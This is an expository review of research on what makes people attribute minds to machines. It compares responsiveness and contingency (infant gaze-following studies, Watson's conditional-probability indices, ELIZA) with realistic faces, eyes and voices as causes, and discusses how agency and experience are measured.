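# Responsiveness, timing and realism as causes of perceived mind in AI

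## Perceived mind, the cues studied, and how attribution is measured

Perceived mind is the set of mental capacities that a person attributes to something, whether or not it has them. People attribute minds to one another, to pets, to God and, increasingly, to software that talks. Psychologists, roboticists and interface designers study which features of a machine lead people to attribute a mind to it. Their experiments do not settle whether any machine really has one.

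Suppose a person tells an AI system about a bad day at work and it replies, "It sounds as if your manager owes you an apology." In one version, the reply comes from an avatar whose skin, lips and voice could pass for a human's, but it starts two seconds late and continues to the end even when the person interrupts with "No, it wasn't my manager." In the other, the same sentence comes from a plastic speaker in a flat synthetic voice, but it starts almost at once and stops when interrupted. Which version seems to understand the person?

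Either answer would be hard to interpret. The two versions differ in face, voice, delay and reaction to interruption, so we couldn't tell which difference caused a preference for one. "Seems to understand" is also vague. It could mean that the AI seems human, that it seems to have thoughts, or only that it gave a good answer.

### Agency and experience

The usual way of scoring perceived mind goes back to a web survey. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) had visitors compare thirteen characters two at a time, including a frog, a family dog, an infant, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey dealt with one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or with a personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. In the 2,399 completed surveys, the capacities formed two groups, and ratings within each group rose and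 fell together across characters. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy, personality and consciousness, among others. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Recognising that someone is sad counts towards agency, while being sad counts towards experience, so a chatbot that correctly names a user's mood can score on agency and get nothing on experience. The two scores also correlated with different moral attitudes. Judgements of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more with its agency (r = 0.82) than with its experience (r = 0.22), while reluctance to harm it correlated more with experience (r = 0.85) than with agency (r = 0.26).

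Researchers still dispute how many dimensions mind perception has. In the 2007 data, experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and agency for only 8. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate at least forty entities each, from rocks and viruses to Siri and adult humans, on every capacity in the study. In all four of their studies, a single dimension running from no mind to a highly developed mind fitted the ratings best. They used only eleven capacities in total, though, and accept that a longer list might change the result. Other psychologists using longer lists have found three dimensions but disagree on which three.

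Measuring agency and experience separately remains useful for machines because the two scores tend to differ. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people in public places and gave each fifteen minutes with an AI companion. Participants then rated its agency at 3.92 and its experience at 2.29 on average, on scales from 1 to 7.

### The cues

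Most of the cues that experimenters vary appear somewhere in the example of the avatar and the speaker.

| Cue | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency in time | When one party acts depends on when the other acts | The speaker falls silent as the person cuts in |
| Contingency in content | What one party says or does depends on what the other has just said or done | The reply mentions the manager |
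| Latency | Time from the end of a person's message or turn to the start of the reply | Two seconds for the avatar, a fraction of a second for the speaker |
| Turn-taking | How speakers time who talks when, including gaps, overlaps and interruptions | The avatar talks over the person |
| Backchannel | A short signal from the listener while the other keeps the turn | Absent from both; an "mm-hm" during the story would count |
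| Realism of looks | How closely appearance matches a human's | The avatar's skin and lips |
| Realism of voice | How closely the sound of the speech matches a human's | The avatar's voice against the synthetic one |

Responsiveness is the degree to which a system's behaviour, in timing or content, depends on what the person has just done. It is different from speed. A system that always replies exactly two seconds after the person finishes is slow, but the timing of its reply depends entirely on the person. A recorded "mm-hm" that plays at every pause also depends on the person for its timing, but almost not at all for its content. A considered letter that arrives a week later depends on the person for its content, but almost not at all for its timing. In conversation between people, the most common gap between turns is about a fifth of a second, according to turn-taking research cited by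 Cochinescu (2026) in *Perceived AGI*. To stop when interrupted, a voice system must be able to listen while it speaks, an ability engineers call full-duplex.

Experimenters can test timing without language or anything that looks like a partner by using a sensorimotor contingency, a regular link between one's own movement and what one then senses. In an infant study that Butko and Movellan (2010) describe, for example, a mobile turned whenever the infant moved its head.

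Researchers use "realism" for several things. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* separates photographic realism (how real an image looks) from anthropomorphic realism (how human it looks). A cartoon face can look very human without looking real. The review adds behavioural realism, the degree to which a virtual figure acts as a person would, for instance by blinking, shifting position or seeming to breathe. Some studies use "behavioural realism" for idle movement, such as blinking on a timer, and others for movement that reacts to the viewer, and only the second is responsiveness.

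The table does not include two other influences, which are what the system says about itself or the user and what the person already believes about the system. An experimenter can vary belief without changing the system. Banks and Li gave every participant the same companion, named Jackie, and changed only the introduction. Half read that Jackie was a program that "computes" and has no mind or emotion behind its social functions, and half read that it "thinks" and has a deep mind and emotion.

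### The yoked control

Testing responsiveness requires a comparison that lacks it but is otherwise the same, which is hard to arrange. In the still-face procedure, which developmental psychologists use with infants from about two months, a mother plays normally with her baby and then goes blank, neither talking nor touching. Babies pay less attention and show less pleasure. However, the mother has also stopped smiling, moving and speaking, so her lack of response is only one of the changes. The replay procedure, which *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* rates as the more stringent test, has mother and infant interact over closed-circuit television and then shows the infant a recording of the mother. Her face is as lively as before, but its expressions no longer depend on what the baby does.

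A replay of this kind is a yoked control, which reuses behaviour recorded in another session so that only its dependence on the present person changes. *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”* applies this method to Keepon, a small robot. For eight children aged two to three, an experimenter steered the robot by remote control so that it reacted to what each child did. For the other eight children, the robot replayed those recorded movements. Both groups saw the same repertoire of movement from the same body, so a difference between them points to contingency. With only eight children in each group, however, only a large effect would show reliably.

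Replay works better for studying movement than speech. If a voice assistant replayed its half of somebody else's conversation, its answers would be nonsense, and listeners would notice that long before they noticed the timing. Because a replay removes contingency in both content and timing, experimenters who want to isolate timing in speech have to keep the words appropriate and change only when they are spoken.

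### Four judgements that "understanding" runs together

Whether a thing is human is the easiest judgement to score. Researchers usually use a forced choice, in which participants talk to a person, a program or both and must identify each as human or program. Because there is a correct answer, the results can be compared with guessing. The method descends from Alan Turing, whom Gray and colleagues credit with the criterion that a computer has a mind if a perceiver cannot tell it is not human. But the method misses much of perceived mind, because people also attribute minds to things they know are not human. They readily credit dogs with feelings, for example, and Banks and Li's participants rated Jackie's agency close to the middle of the scale even though they knew it was software.

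Researchers usually use rating scales to measure whether people judge that something has a mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) points out that people find it hard to report what they believe an AI system to be, so questionnaires list specific capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. A few studies also ask directly whether the thing has a mind, yes or no.

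People can also treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) reviews work from the 1990s in which people applied politeness norms to computers while knowing that computers have no feelings. Infants can't answer questionnaires, so researchers watch whether they follow gaze, turning to look where the other party appears to be looking. According to Beier and Carey (2013), infants do this even for an unfamiliar object, provided that it has a face or responds to what they do. Studies with adults rely on questionnaires about social presence, the feeling of being with someone. These measure how people treat a machine less well than behaviour does, since a person may report the feeling and still hang up mid-sentence.

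People also judge whether a system, or a particular answer, is thoughtful or competent. Researchers measure this with quality ratings, often after each exchange, but the ratings can also reflect perceived mind. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their reasoning, participants rated the chatbot's empathy on 101-point sliders. A high score might mean that they found the wording kind, or that they thought the chatbot felt something. Competence also has to be separated from perceived mind, because a system may seem to have more of a mind just because it is cleverer. Cochinescu, who proposes experiments but reports no data, would use the same underlying model in every condition and record both task performance and rated competence.

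### Felt impressions and stated beliefs

Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish mind perception, in which people estimate particular capacities, often quickly, from mind ascription, in which they decide that a thing has a mind. For example, a person may feel that a robot is attending to them but still say that it has no mind. Koban and Banks reanalysed six studies with 967 participants who had all watched or met the same humanoid robot, which a hidden operator controlled. Participants rated the robot on twenty capacities using seven-point scales and also answered yes or no to whether it had "a mind".

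Between 38 and 70 per cent of participants said yes, depending on the study. In the study with the most yes answers, the average rating of the robot's capacity for feeling was only 2.68, well below the midpoint, so a group's average ratings alone don't show how many of its members will say yes. Individual ratings were more informative. Each extra point a participant gave for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.76, while ratings of social and moral capacities made no reliable difference.

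A quick impression of feeling may lead people to judge that an AI has a mind, or they may make that judgment first and then adjust their ratings to justify it. The data fit either order because participants reported both after the encounter. Koban and Banks also discuss why someone might have the impression but not make the judgment. Some people believe that a manufactured thing, or one without a soul, cannot have a mind however it behaves. Others may be embarrassed to admit that they responded socially to a machine.

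Measures that do not depend on a considered answer sometimes give different results from self-reports. Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Perception at Play*, seated 160 people in front of a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time, revealing either a human or the humanoid robot Pepper performing an action such as waving or jogging. After each action, participants chose between high and low agency. They chose "high" about as often for the robot as for the human, but took longer to respond to the robot. The delay may reflect doubt about the robot's mind, or merely the unfamiliar sight of a robot performing these actions. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found similar conflicts across the field between self-reports and measures of behaviour or brain activity.

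Self-report has further weaknesses when the target is a machine. Participants may give the answer they think is respectable, or they may have no answer. When Banks and Li asked for impressions of the AI after the written introduction, many people were unsure or said they could not judge. The items can also mislead. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, note that people sometimes perceive a mind in an object to which they could never attribute hunger, so a scale full of bodily capacities will give it a low score. They instead had people rate the object between pairs of opposite adjectives, which produced two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, that correspond to experience and agency. Behavioural measures avoid these problems but reveal less about which mental capacities people attribute. An infant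 who follows a robot's gaze has treated the robot as something that looks at things, but this doesn't show whether the infant thinks it can feel.

### Three views of the cause

One view is that a thing seems to have a mind mainly because it responds to the person and does so at the right moment, which predicts that the plain speaker will seem to understand better. A second view is that human-like looks and voices matter most, which predicts that the avatar will. A third view is that the impression comes from what the system says and what the person already believes about it. Both versions speak the same sentence to the same person, so on this view they should seem to understand about equally well.

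## The view that responsiveness makes a thing seem to have a mind

The best evidence for this view comes from babies. Adults understand a talking machine's words and already have opinions about robots and software, so experimenters have trouble telling what adults are reacting to. A two-month-old has no language and no opinions about machines. If it responds socially to a toy that reacts to it, and ignores an identical toy that does not, then words, looks and prior beliefs cannot explain the difference.

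### Toys and robots that react

In 1972 the developmental psychologist John S. Watson (not the behaviourist John B. Watson) published an experiment in which two-month-olds could set off a toy hanging above their cribs by moving. Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution*, describe the movements as head movements, but Watson, in a later paper with Javier Movellan, recalled leg kicks. In both accounts, the infants learned to control the toy and began to smile and coo at it. Infants in a yoked control, whose toy moved regardless of what they did, did not react this way. Watson proposed that infants rely on contingency more than on features such as eyes to recognise other people.

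But smiling is weak evidence of perceived mind, because a baby might just enjoy making something happen. A better test is whether infants treat a reactive object as something that looks at things. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, built a dog-sized, lopsided lump of brown fur with a beeper and a light inside. One version had two eye holes, a felt nose and ears, and the other had no face. Each twelve-month-old sat opposite one of them for a minute. In the responsive conditions, the object beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved. In the yoked conditions, it beeped and flashed as often as it had for a partner infant in a responsive condition, regardless of what the infant did. Another group faced a human stranger, who answered sounds with "um hum" or "really" and movements with winks.

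The object or stranger then turned 45 degrees to one side, four times in all. Coders counted the infant's looks to that side and subtracted the looks to the other side, so a score of zero means no preference. Infants who had met the responsive, faceless object scored 1.35 on average, and 14 of the 20 looked more often in the direction it had turned. Infants who had met the unresponsive, faceless object scored −0.46, which does not differ reliably from zero. The object's shape, fur and turning movement were the same in both conditions, so the infants were not just following anything that rotates.

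Two other results from this experiment bear on the rival view that looks matter most. The human stranger scored 1.62, hardly more than the 1.54 of the responsive object with a face, so a real human face, body and voice added nothing measurable. But the object with a face also scored 1.18 when it ignored the infant. Either a crude face or responsiveness alone was therefore enough to produce following, and having both did not clearly produce more. The experiment leaves open whether responsiveness is the stronger cue.

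The experiment is also flawed because the two groups differed in what they had seen the object do with somebody else, as well as in how it behaved toward them. Before the minute began, an assistant said hello to the object in front of the infant. In the responsive conditions the object turned to the assistant, beeped and flashed in reply, while in the yoked conditions it sat silent.

Movellan and Watson (2002), in *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem*, report an experiment without any such greeting. They ran it in 1986, before the one with the furry object, but published only a short abstract at the time. Twenty-eight infants, about ten months old on average, sat in front of a robot that was just a box-like head with an abstract pattern on each side and no eyes. For half of them, a computer made the robot behave as if it could hear in all directions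 but see from only one side. It turned that side towards sounds, and it reacted to sights only in front of that side. The computer could not detect the infant's sounds and movements, so Movellan signalled them with a joystick. Each of the other fourteen infants got the same lights, sounds and turns as an infant in the first group, at the same intervals, regardless of what they did themselves.

During the three and a half minutes of interaction, infants with the responsive robot made 10.3 sounds or sudden movements a minute, and those in the control group made 1.8. When the robot later turned to one side, the responsive group looked the same way on 32 per cent of test trials and the control group on 18 per cent. The second difference is less certain because Movellan and Watson dropped one pair of infants from the analysis as outliers. They used one-tailed tests for both differences, which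 count only differences in the predicted direction and are easier to pass.

Some of the infants seemed to be testing the robot. They would make a sound, and if the robot responded, they stopped moving and stared at it for about ten seconds before making another. These pauses grew shorter as the session went on. One infant laughed and babbled at the robot so loudly that a staff member came in to see what was wrong. The infants in the control group soon looked bored.

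Johnson and her colleagues think that contingency and faces are both signs of a thing with intentions, and that infants follow its "gaze" because they attribute intentions to it. They cite a study in which adults watched the same furry object. Adults said things like "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it" in all three object conditions in which infants had followed its turns, but never in the fourth. Movellan and Watson suggest, more modestly, that infants may sort the things they meet by how those things respond, and then use on a new thing whatever behaviour has worked with others that respond in the same way. Humans would be prominent in one such group, but an infant could form it without any idea of a mind.

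Gaze following alone cannot decide between these explanations. Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) note in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* that, according to learning theorists, infants can pick up the habit through simple reinforcement, without understanding anyone's mental states. They add that engineers have taught a robot to follow gaze in a similar way. Infant studies therefore show that responsiveness makes babies treat an object as they treat people, but not that babies attribute a mind to it. The adults' descriptions are more direct evidence that responsiveness makes a thing seem to have a mind.

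### Measuring contingency with two probabilities

Any two busy streams of events will sometimes coincide, so "it reacts to me" needs a measure. Watson (1997), in *Contingency and its 2 indexes within conditional-probability analysis*, compared four possible bases for detecting that one's behaviour has an effect: closeness in time, correlation, conditional probability and logical implication. He argued that conditional probability is statistically the most powerful, partly because it provides two separate numbers:

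- The forward index is the probability that a response follows an act: the number of acts with a response soon after them, divided by the number of acts.
- The backward index is the probability that an act came before a response: the number of responses with an act shortly before them, divided by the number of responses.

Johnson and colleagues defined "soon" as within one second. Suppose an infant makes 20 sounds in three minutes and a toy beeps 20 times. Sixteen of the beeps come within a second of a sound, each after a different sound. The forward and backward indices are then both 16/20, or 0.8. A mirror reflects every movement and shows no others, so both indices are 1.

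If the toy's 20 beeps fall at random moments in the 180 seconds, the chance that a particular beep lands in the second after a given sound is 1/180, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (179/180)²⁰, or about 0.105. The backward index is about the same, because the 20 one-second windows that follow the sounds cover roughly a ninth of the session. A toy that beeps at random will therefore still seem to answer about one in ten of the infant's sounds.

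The two indices come apart when a thing is very busy or very quiet.

| Toy | Acts | Responses | Responses within 1 s of an act | Forward index | Backward index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually answers, sometimes beeps unprompted | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mirror | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Beeps at random | 20 | 20 | about 2 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Beeps every second without stopping | 20 | 180 | 20 | 1 | 0.11 |
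| Answers one act in four, otherwise silent | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1 |

An infant who noticed only that a beep followed every sound it made would mistake a toy that beeps constantly for a perfectly responsive one. The backward index, the share of beeps that follow something the infant did, is lower for this toy because it also beeps when the infant does nothing. The quiet toy doesn't respond to most of what the infant does, but the infant causes every beep it makes.

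Johnson and colleagues used both numbers to check their conditions. A responsive object had to react to at least 75 per cent of an infant's behaviours (the forward index). For an unresponsive object, fewer than half of its own behaviours could fall within a second of something the infant did (the backward index). On average, the object reacted to 90 per cent of the infant's behaviours in the responsive conditions and to 14 per cent in the yoked conditions, not far above the rate for the random toy.

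These indices depend heavily on the window chosen. A three-second window raises the random toy's forward index to about 0.29, while a one-second window gives a forward index of zero to a machine that always takes two seconds to answer, however responsive it is. Comparisons that use these indices need to state the window and ideally try several. Adults face the same problem in experiments where timing is the only cue to another person's presence, since they cannot know in advance how soon a reply should come.

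### Why imperfect contingency suggests another agent

A mirror responds perfectly to a person's movements, but people don't take it for another agent. Beier and Carey give the sound of a piano one is playing as another example of perfect contingency without a second agent. Watson's explanation is that when a baby kicks, it always feels the kick and sees its leg move at the same instant, whereas other people respond often but sometimes late or not at all. A perfect match between action and sensation therefore indicates the baby's own body, while a high but imperfect match indicates another person. Watson thought that infants prefer imperfect matches from about four months, and that this preference draws them towards people.

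Some evidence fits this account. Movellan and Watson cite a study by Ann Bigelow in which infants of four to five months vocalised most to strangers who were about as responsive as the infant's own mother, and less to strangers who were either more or less responsive than she was. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* (2020) fits less well. It found that six-month-olds preferred the high level of contingency they got from an adult who imitated them, though the sample was small and mostly male. This need not contradict Watson, since an adult who copies a baby still lags behind and makes mistakes, unlike a mirror. But it does suggest that infants prefer contingency closer to perfect than "imperfect" implies.

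The two indices also cannot distinguish an agent from a faulty device. A lamp with a loose connection might come on for eight presses of the switch in ten, but nobody takes it for an agent, so imperfect responsiveness must be of the right kind to suggest one. One proposal is that infants look for the back-and-forth pattern of turn-taking. Tauzin and Gergely add that the content of the replies matters as well as their timing.

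They argue that a predator that copied every movement of its prey would never get closer to it, and one that moved at random would catch it only by luck. To catch the prey, the predator's movements have to differ from the prey's but still depend on them. Similarly, in conversation, a reply that repeats the question adds no information, and one unrelated to the question doesn't answer it. So when two things are pursuing a goal together, or telling each other something, each one's behaviour should be partly predictable from the other's.

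To test whether infants use this as a cue, they showed ten-month-olds cartoons of two drop-shaped figures that took turns making three sounds each. The figures had no faces and did not move, and a glow showed which one was making the sounds. The rhythm was the same in every condition, with a second and a half between turns, so only the content of the turns differed. In the identical condition, A-B-C got the reply A-B-C. In the partly predictable condition, the reply always began with the same sound, repeated the second sound half the time and never repeated the third, so A-B-C might get A-B-E or A-D-E. In the random condition, A-B-C got D-E-F. Each condition had 48 infants. In the test, one figure appeared alone between two objects, beeped and turned towards one of them, six times, while an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked.

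After partly predictable exchanges, infants looked more at the object the figure had turned towards than at the other one. On a scale adjusted for where infants had looked before the first turn, the averages were 0.060 for the indicated object and −0.009 for the other. The corresponding averages were 0.013 and 0.024 after identical exchanges, and 0.023 and 0.021 after random ones. Neither of these differences was reliable. In an earlier study by the same authors, infants also did not follow the turn of a single figure that produced varied sounds with nobody to answer.

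Tauzin and Gergely describe the relation between predictability and perceived agency as an upside-down U, but they tested only three levels of predictability, so the location of the peak is unknown. The effect was moderate in size. Only the infants in the random condition were new. Those in the identical and partly predictable conditions came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not assign infants to all three conditions at once. Infants also tend to look longer at moderately predictable events of any kind, so the partly predictable cartoons may simply have held their attention better. However, infants in all three conditions looked at the turning figure itself about equally.

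According to Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, infants of six and a half months look longer, which is usually a sign of surprise, when a person or a humanlike robot makes a needless detour on the way to a target. They show no surprise when a plain block that has always taken the same route does so. But if they have seen the block go around an obstacle by either of two equally short routes, its needless detour surprises them too. Behaviour that varies while still fitting the circumstances again seems to lead infants to treat a faceless object as an agent, even though the block never reacts to them. Reacting to a person may therefore not be the only kind of flexible behaviour that makes a thing seem to have a mind.

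### The objection that contingency is not enough

Beier and Carey doubted that infants respond to contingency as such. In earlier studies, infants had watched a new object "converse" with an adult who always talked to it, smiled and waited for its answers. The infants may have recognised a friendly social scene and inferred that anything taking part in it must be an agent. To test this, Beier and Carey kept the object's responses the same and changed what the adult did.

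The first three experiments used 175 infants aged twelve to thirteen months and a furry, faceless box that beeped and flashed for a minute. In the first, a man either chatted to the box, smiled and clapped his hands at it playfully, or looked silently at the floor while the box beeped at its usual times. The second repeated the chatting and silent conditions with new infants and added one in which a man clapped two wooden sticks together, expressionless, with his eyes on his hands. The box responded to his claps just as it had to speech. In the third, the man clapped the sticks in the same way but stared at the front of the box throughout, in case infants had ignored the box because he did. In each experiment, the box then turned to one side four times, and coders scored how much longer the infant looked to that side than to the other.

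The fourth experiment tested 89 adults and replaced the fur with a smooth green surface so that nothing about the object resembled an animal. The adults then explained in writing why "the thing on the stage" had turned, and coders counted those who used mental terms such as looking, wanting or talking. One group had seen no person during the exchange, only the green object responding to the flashing lights of a second object, a bundle of pink foam tubes.

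| What happened before the object turned | Infants' mean score | Adults who used mental terms |
|---|---|---|
| Man chats, object answers | 2.56 and 2.10 | 11 of 19 |
| Man claps hands and smiles, object answers | 2.05 | Not tested |
| Man claps sticks, looks at his hands, object answers | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Man claps sticks, looks at the object, object answers | −0.49 | 2 of 17 |
| Man silent, object beeps anyway | −0.20 and −0.40 | 3 of 16 |
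| Man chats, object stays silent | Not tested | 6 of 20 |
| Second object flashes, object answers | Not tested | 2 of 17 |

Infants followed the object only after the chat and the hand-clapping game. The hand-clapping result is shaky because it disappeared when Beier and Carey scored the infants' first looks or number of looks instead of total looking time. The stick-clapping results are clearer. The object was as responsive as in the chat, but infants treated it no differently from an object that beeped beside a silent man. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about five to one in each version. Adults showed the same pattern.

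Adults might have seen an agent at first and then changed their minds because a man clapping sticks at an object looked so odd. Beier and Carey used the foam tubes to check this. People have no expectations about how two unfamiliar objects should interact, so they had no reason to withdraw a first impression, yet only 2 of 17 used mental terms. Adults who did use mental terms might also have been only playing along with the man's pretence. But he pretended just as much when the object stayed silent, and then 6 of 20 people used mental terms, compared with 11 of 19 when it answered. A friendly human partner was not enough to make the object seem to have a mind unless the object also answered.

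Defenders of the responsiveness view can accept all of this and reply that it concerns the wrong situation. In all four experiments, people watched an object respond to somebody else, whereas a person who uses a machine takes part in the exchange. *The Role of Second-Person Information in the Development of Social Understanding* describes the difference in terms of prediction. Someone in an interaction can learn how their own actions predict the other's and how the other's predict theirs. An onlooker can only watch the two fit together and cannot try something out, whereas Movellan and Watson's infants could make a sound and wait.

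Beier and Carey draw the same distinction. They suggest that babies have one mechanism for contingency with their own behaviour, which may respond to the pattern alone, whatever the actions are, and another for contingency between other parties, which takes social context into account. In support of the first, they cite experiments in which eight-month-olds followed an animated figure that had moved in response to their gaze, and twelve-month-olds followed one that had moved in response to their leg kicks, which, like clapping sticks, are not conversational gestures.

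The reply works well for Movellan and Watson's robot, which reacted to the infants directly and had no friendly adult to vouch for it. It is weaker for the furry object of Johnson and colleagues, because the infants had first watched an assistant greet it. And it doesn't explain Tauzin and Gergely's result, in which the infants were onlookers and neither party smiled, had a face or resembled anything familiar. Perhaps the infants took the partly predictable content as a sign that the two figures were communicating, as infants in the other laboratory had taken smiles and speech. In the stick-clapping exchange, the beeps came at the right moments but had no evident connection with the claps. But content can't be the whole explanation, because the hand claps got the same beeps and infants did follow the object after those, at least on the main measure. An experiment that put the infant, and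 then an adult, into the exchange and varied timing and content separately would help settle the matter.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, the standard early example of a machine that seemed to understand, was a program with no body. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in 1966. People typed to it on a typewriter connected to a computer, and it typed back. Its best-known set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

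ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and tried to fit the sentence to a pattern attached to it. "It seems that you hate me" fits a pattern made of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". ELIZA put the words between "you" and "me" into a template and produced "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it used a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the person had mentioned earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, a woman types "my boyfriend made me come here". Many lines later, when she types only "Bullies", the reply is a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend.

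Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. ELIZA is the natural case to cite for the view that responsiveness matters most. It had no face, voice or knowledge of the world, but it answered every message, often in the person's own words. These answers even have something like the structure that worked on Tauzin and Gergely's infants, since they repeat part of the previous message and change the rest. Stock replies such as "Please go on" depend on the person only for their timing.

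People who put more weight on words and beliefs also cite ELIZA as evidence, using an argument from Weizenbaum. He had the program play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. On this reading, the program supplied plausible sentences and the role of therapist, and users' expectations made it seem to understand.

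People who think realism matters most can also draw some support from ELIZA. Typed text was the one medium in which a computer of 1966 could look exactly like a person, because a person using the same typewriter would have produced the same printed letters. They can argue that ELIZA shows what happens when nothing about a machine's appearance reveals that it is a machine, and that a crude face or a synthetic voice might have stopped people from seeing a mind in it.

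The ELIZA case does not show which of these readings is right, because Weizenbaum described a program and did not run a controlled experiment on its users. A yoked control would have sent each person replies that ELIZA had given to someone else, in the same therapist's manner but unrelated to what the person had just typed. Later researchers came closer to this comparison by varying how much a chatbot's messages drew on what the user had said earlier.

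## The view that human-like looks and voices do

People see a robot's face or hear a voice assistant's first word before the machine has responded to anything they do. If realism matters most, much of the impression of mind is already in place by then. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), the information-systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt explains the effect of voices by stimulus generalisation, the habit of applying what one has learned about one thing to similar things. Everyone a person has ever talked to had a human voice and a mind, so a machine with a human voice seems to have a mind too. Schmitt adds that people may respond this way even when they know the voice is a machine's. The same reasoning applies to faces.

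Looks are also easier than responsiveness to test on their own. A picture doesn't respond to anyone, so experimenters can change how human a face looks without changing how it behaves.

### Faces between machine and human

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, used software to morph a robot's face into a person's in two stages. They started with EDDIE, a mechanical-looking robot head from the Technical University of Munich, and morphed it into S2, a humanoid head whose outer shell hides the wiring and gives it an oval face. They then morphed S2 into a photograph of a person. Both stages moved in steps of 10 per cent. Online, 160 people rated each picture on five seven-point scales: how alive the face looked, how much it looked as if it had a mind, whether it would feel pain if it tripped and fell on hard ground, whether it liked to hang out with friends, and whether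 it would be interesting to talk to.

The ratings hardly changed between the two robots, so perceived mind did not rise steadily with human-likeness from EDDIE to the person. The "mind" rating rose by about 0.03 points per picture at first, then by about 0.44 once the face was roughly a quarter human.

In a second experiment, 158 other people saw eleven of the pictures, 20 per cent apart, and answered 39 questions about each one. The ratings again stayed almost flat and then rose sharply, but this time the rise began when the face was about half human. The table gives the results for four of the eight groups of questions.

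| Questions about | Rating at the mechanical end | Rise per 20% step before the threshold | Rise per 20% step after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.89 |
| Being alive and aware | 1.82 | 0.08 | 1.78 |
| Acting independently | 2.47 | 0.06 | 1.58 |
| Learning and thinking | 2.71 | 0.09 | 1.39 |

Participants rated even the mechanical face as somewhat able to think and act, but barely able to feel. Adding human features raised the emotion ratings fastest. A human-like appearance seems to increase perceived experience (the capacity to feel) more than perceived agency (the capacity to think and act).

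Martini and colleagues propose that people judge minds in two steps. They first decide whether a face belongs to the kind of thing that could have a mind, and extra human detail makes no difference if they decide it doesn't. Otherwise, they go on to judge particular capacities, and each additional human feature affects their judgment.

The data support a bend in the curve better than they support a fixed threshold. The threshold doubled between the two experiments, perhaps because more specific questions made people stricter or because they had fewer pictures to compare. In the first experiment, a smooth curve fitted the ratings almost exactly as well as two straight lines with a break between them (74.1 against 73.8 on a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better). Only the second experiment clearly favoured the break, which scored 74.3 against 142.0 for the curve. Martini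 and colleagues also conclude that the threshold is the same for every mental capacity. The thresholds did nearly coincide in the second experiment, but in the first, faces began to look alive nearly three pictures before they began to seem capable of pain, and the margins of error for those two thresholds do not overlap.

The researchers note a more basic problem. They never blended the mechanical robot directly with the person, because the mixtures would not have looked like any kind of agent. The bend might therefore come from joining two separate series of pictures, one of which contains no human.

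For avatars, a threshold would mean that making a plainly robotic face slightly more human has little effect, while an equally small change to a face that is already mostly human has a large one. The avatar in the opening example, whose skin and lips could pass for a human's, would be at the top of the range where small changes matter most. An experimenter who compared two machines below the threshold could find no effect of looks and wrongly conclude that looks never matter. The result may not carry over to cartoon avatars, which can look human without looking real.

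People can perceive a mind in something that doesn't look human. Martini and colleagues cite the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed in 1944 that people attribute intentions to plain geometric shapes that move as if interacting, such as a big triangle chasing a small one. The threshold can therefore only apply to what people infer from a motionless face.

### Eyes

Martini and colleagues describe a study in which Christine Looser and Thalia Wheatley morphed puppet faces into human faces. Viewers relied far more on the eyes than on the nose or skin when they judged whether a face was alive.

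Many new humanoid robots have no eyes. Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster tested how this affects people's perception of a robot's mind. Their study appeared in *Consciousness and Cognition* and was announced in Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025). They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, in pairs that were identical except that one robot's eyes had been digitally removed. The robots had either adult or childlike proportions, and either a moulded face or a screen.

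In *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026), 200 adults each saw 24 pictures of robots and answered four questions about each robot on a nine-point scale, such as whether it could act with self-control or feel fear. They rated robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience, and the difference was larger for childlike robots. They also rated robots with screens slightly above those with moulded faces. The researchers suspect that people associate screens with advanced computing. A screen looks less like a human head than a moulded face does, so overall human-likeness cannot explain all of these ratings.

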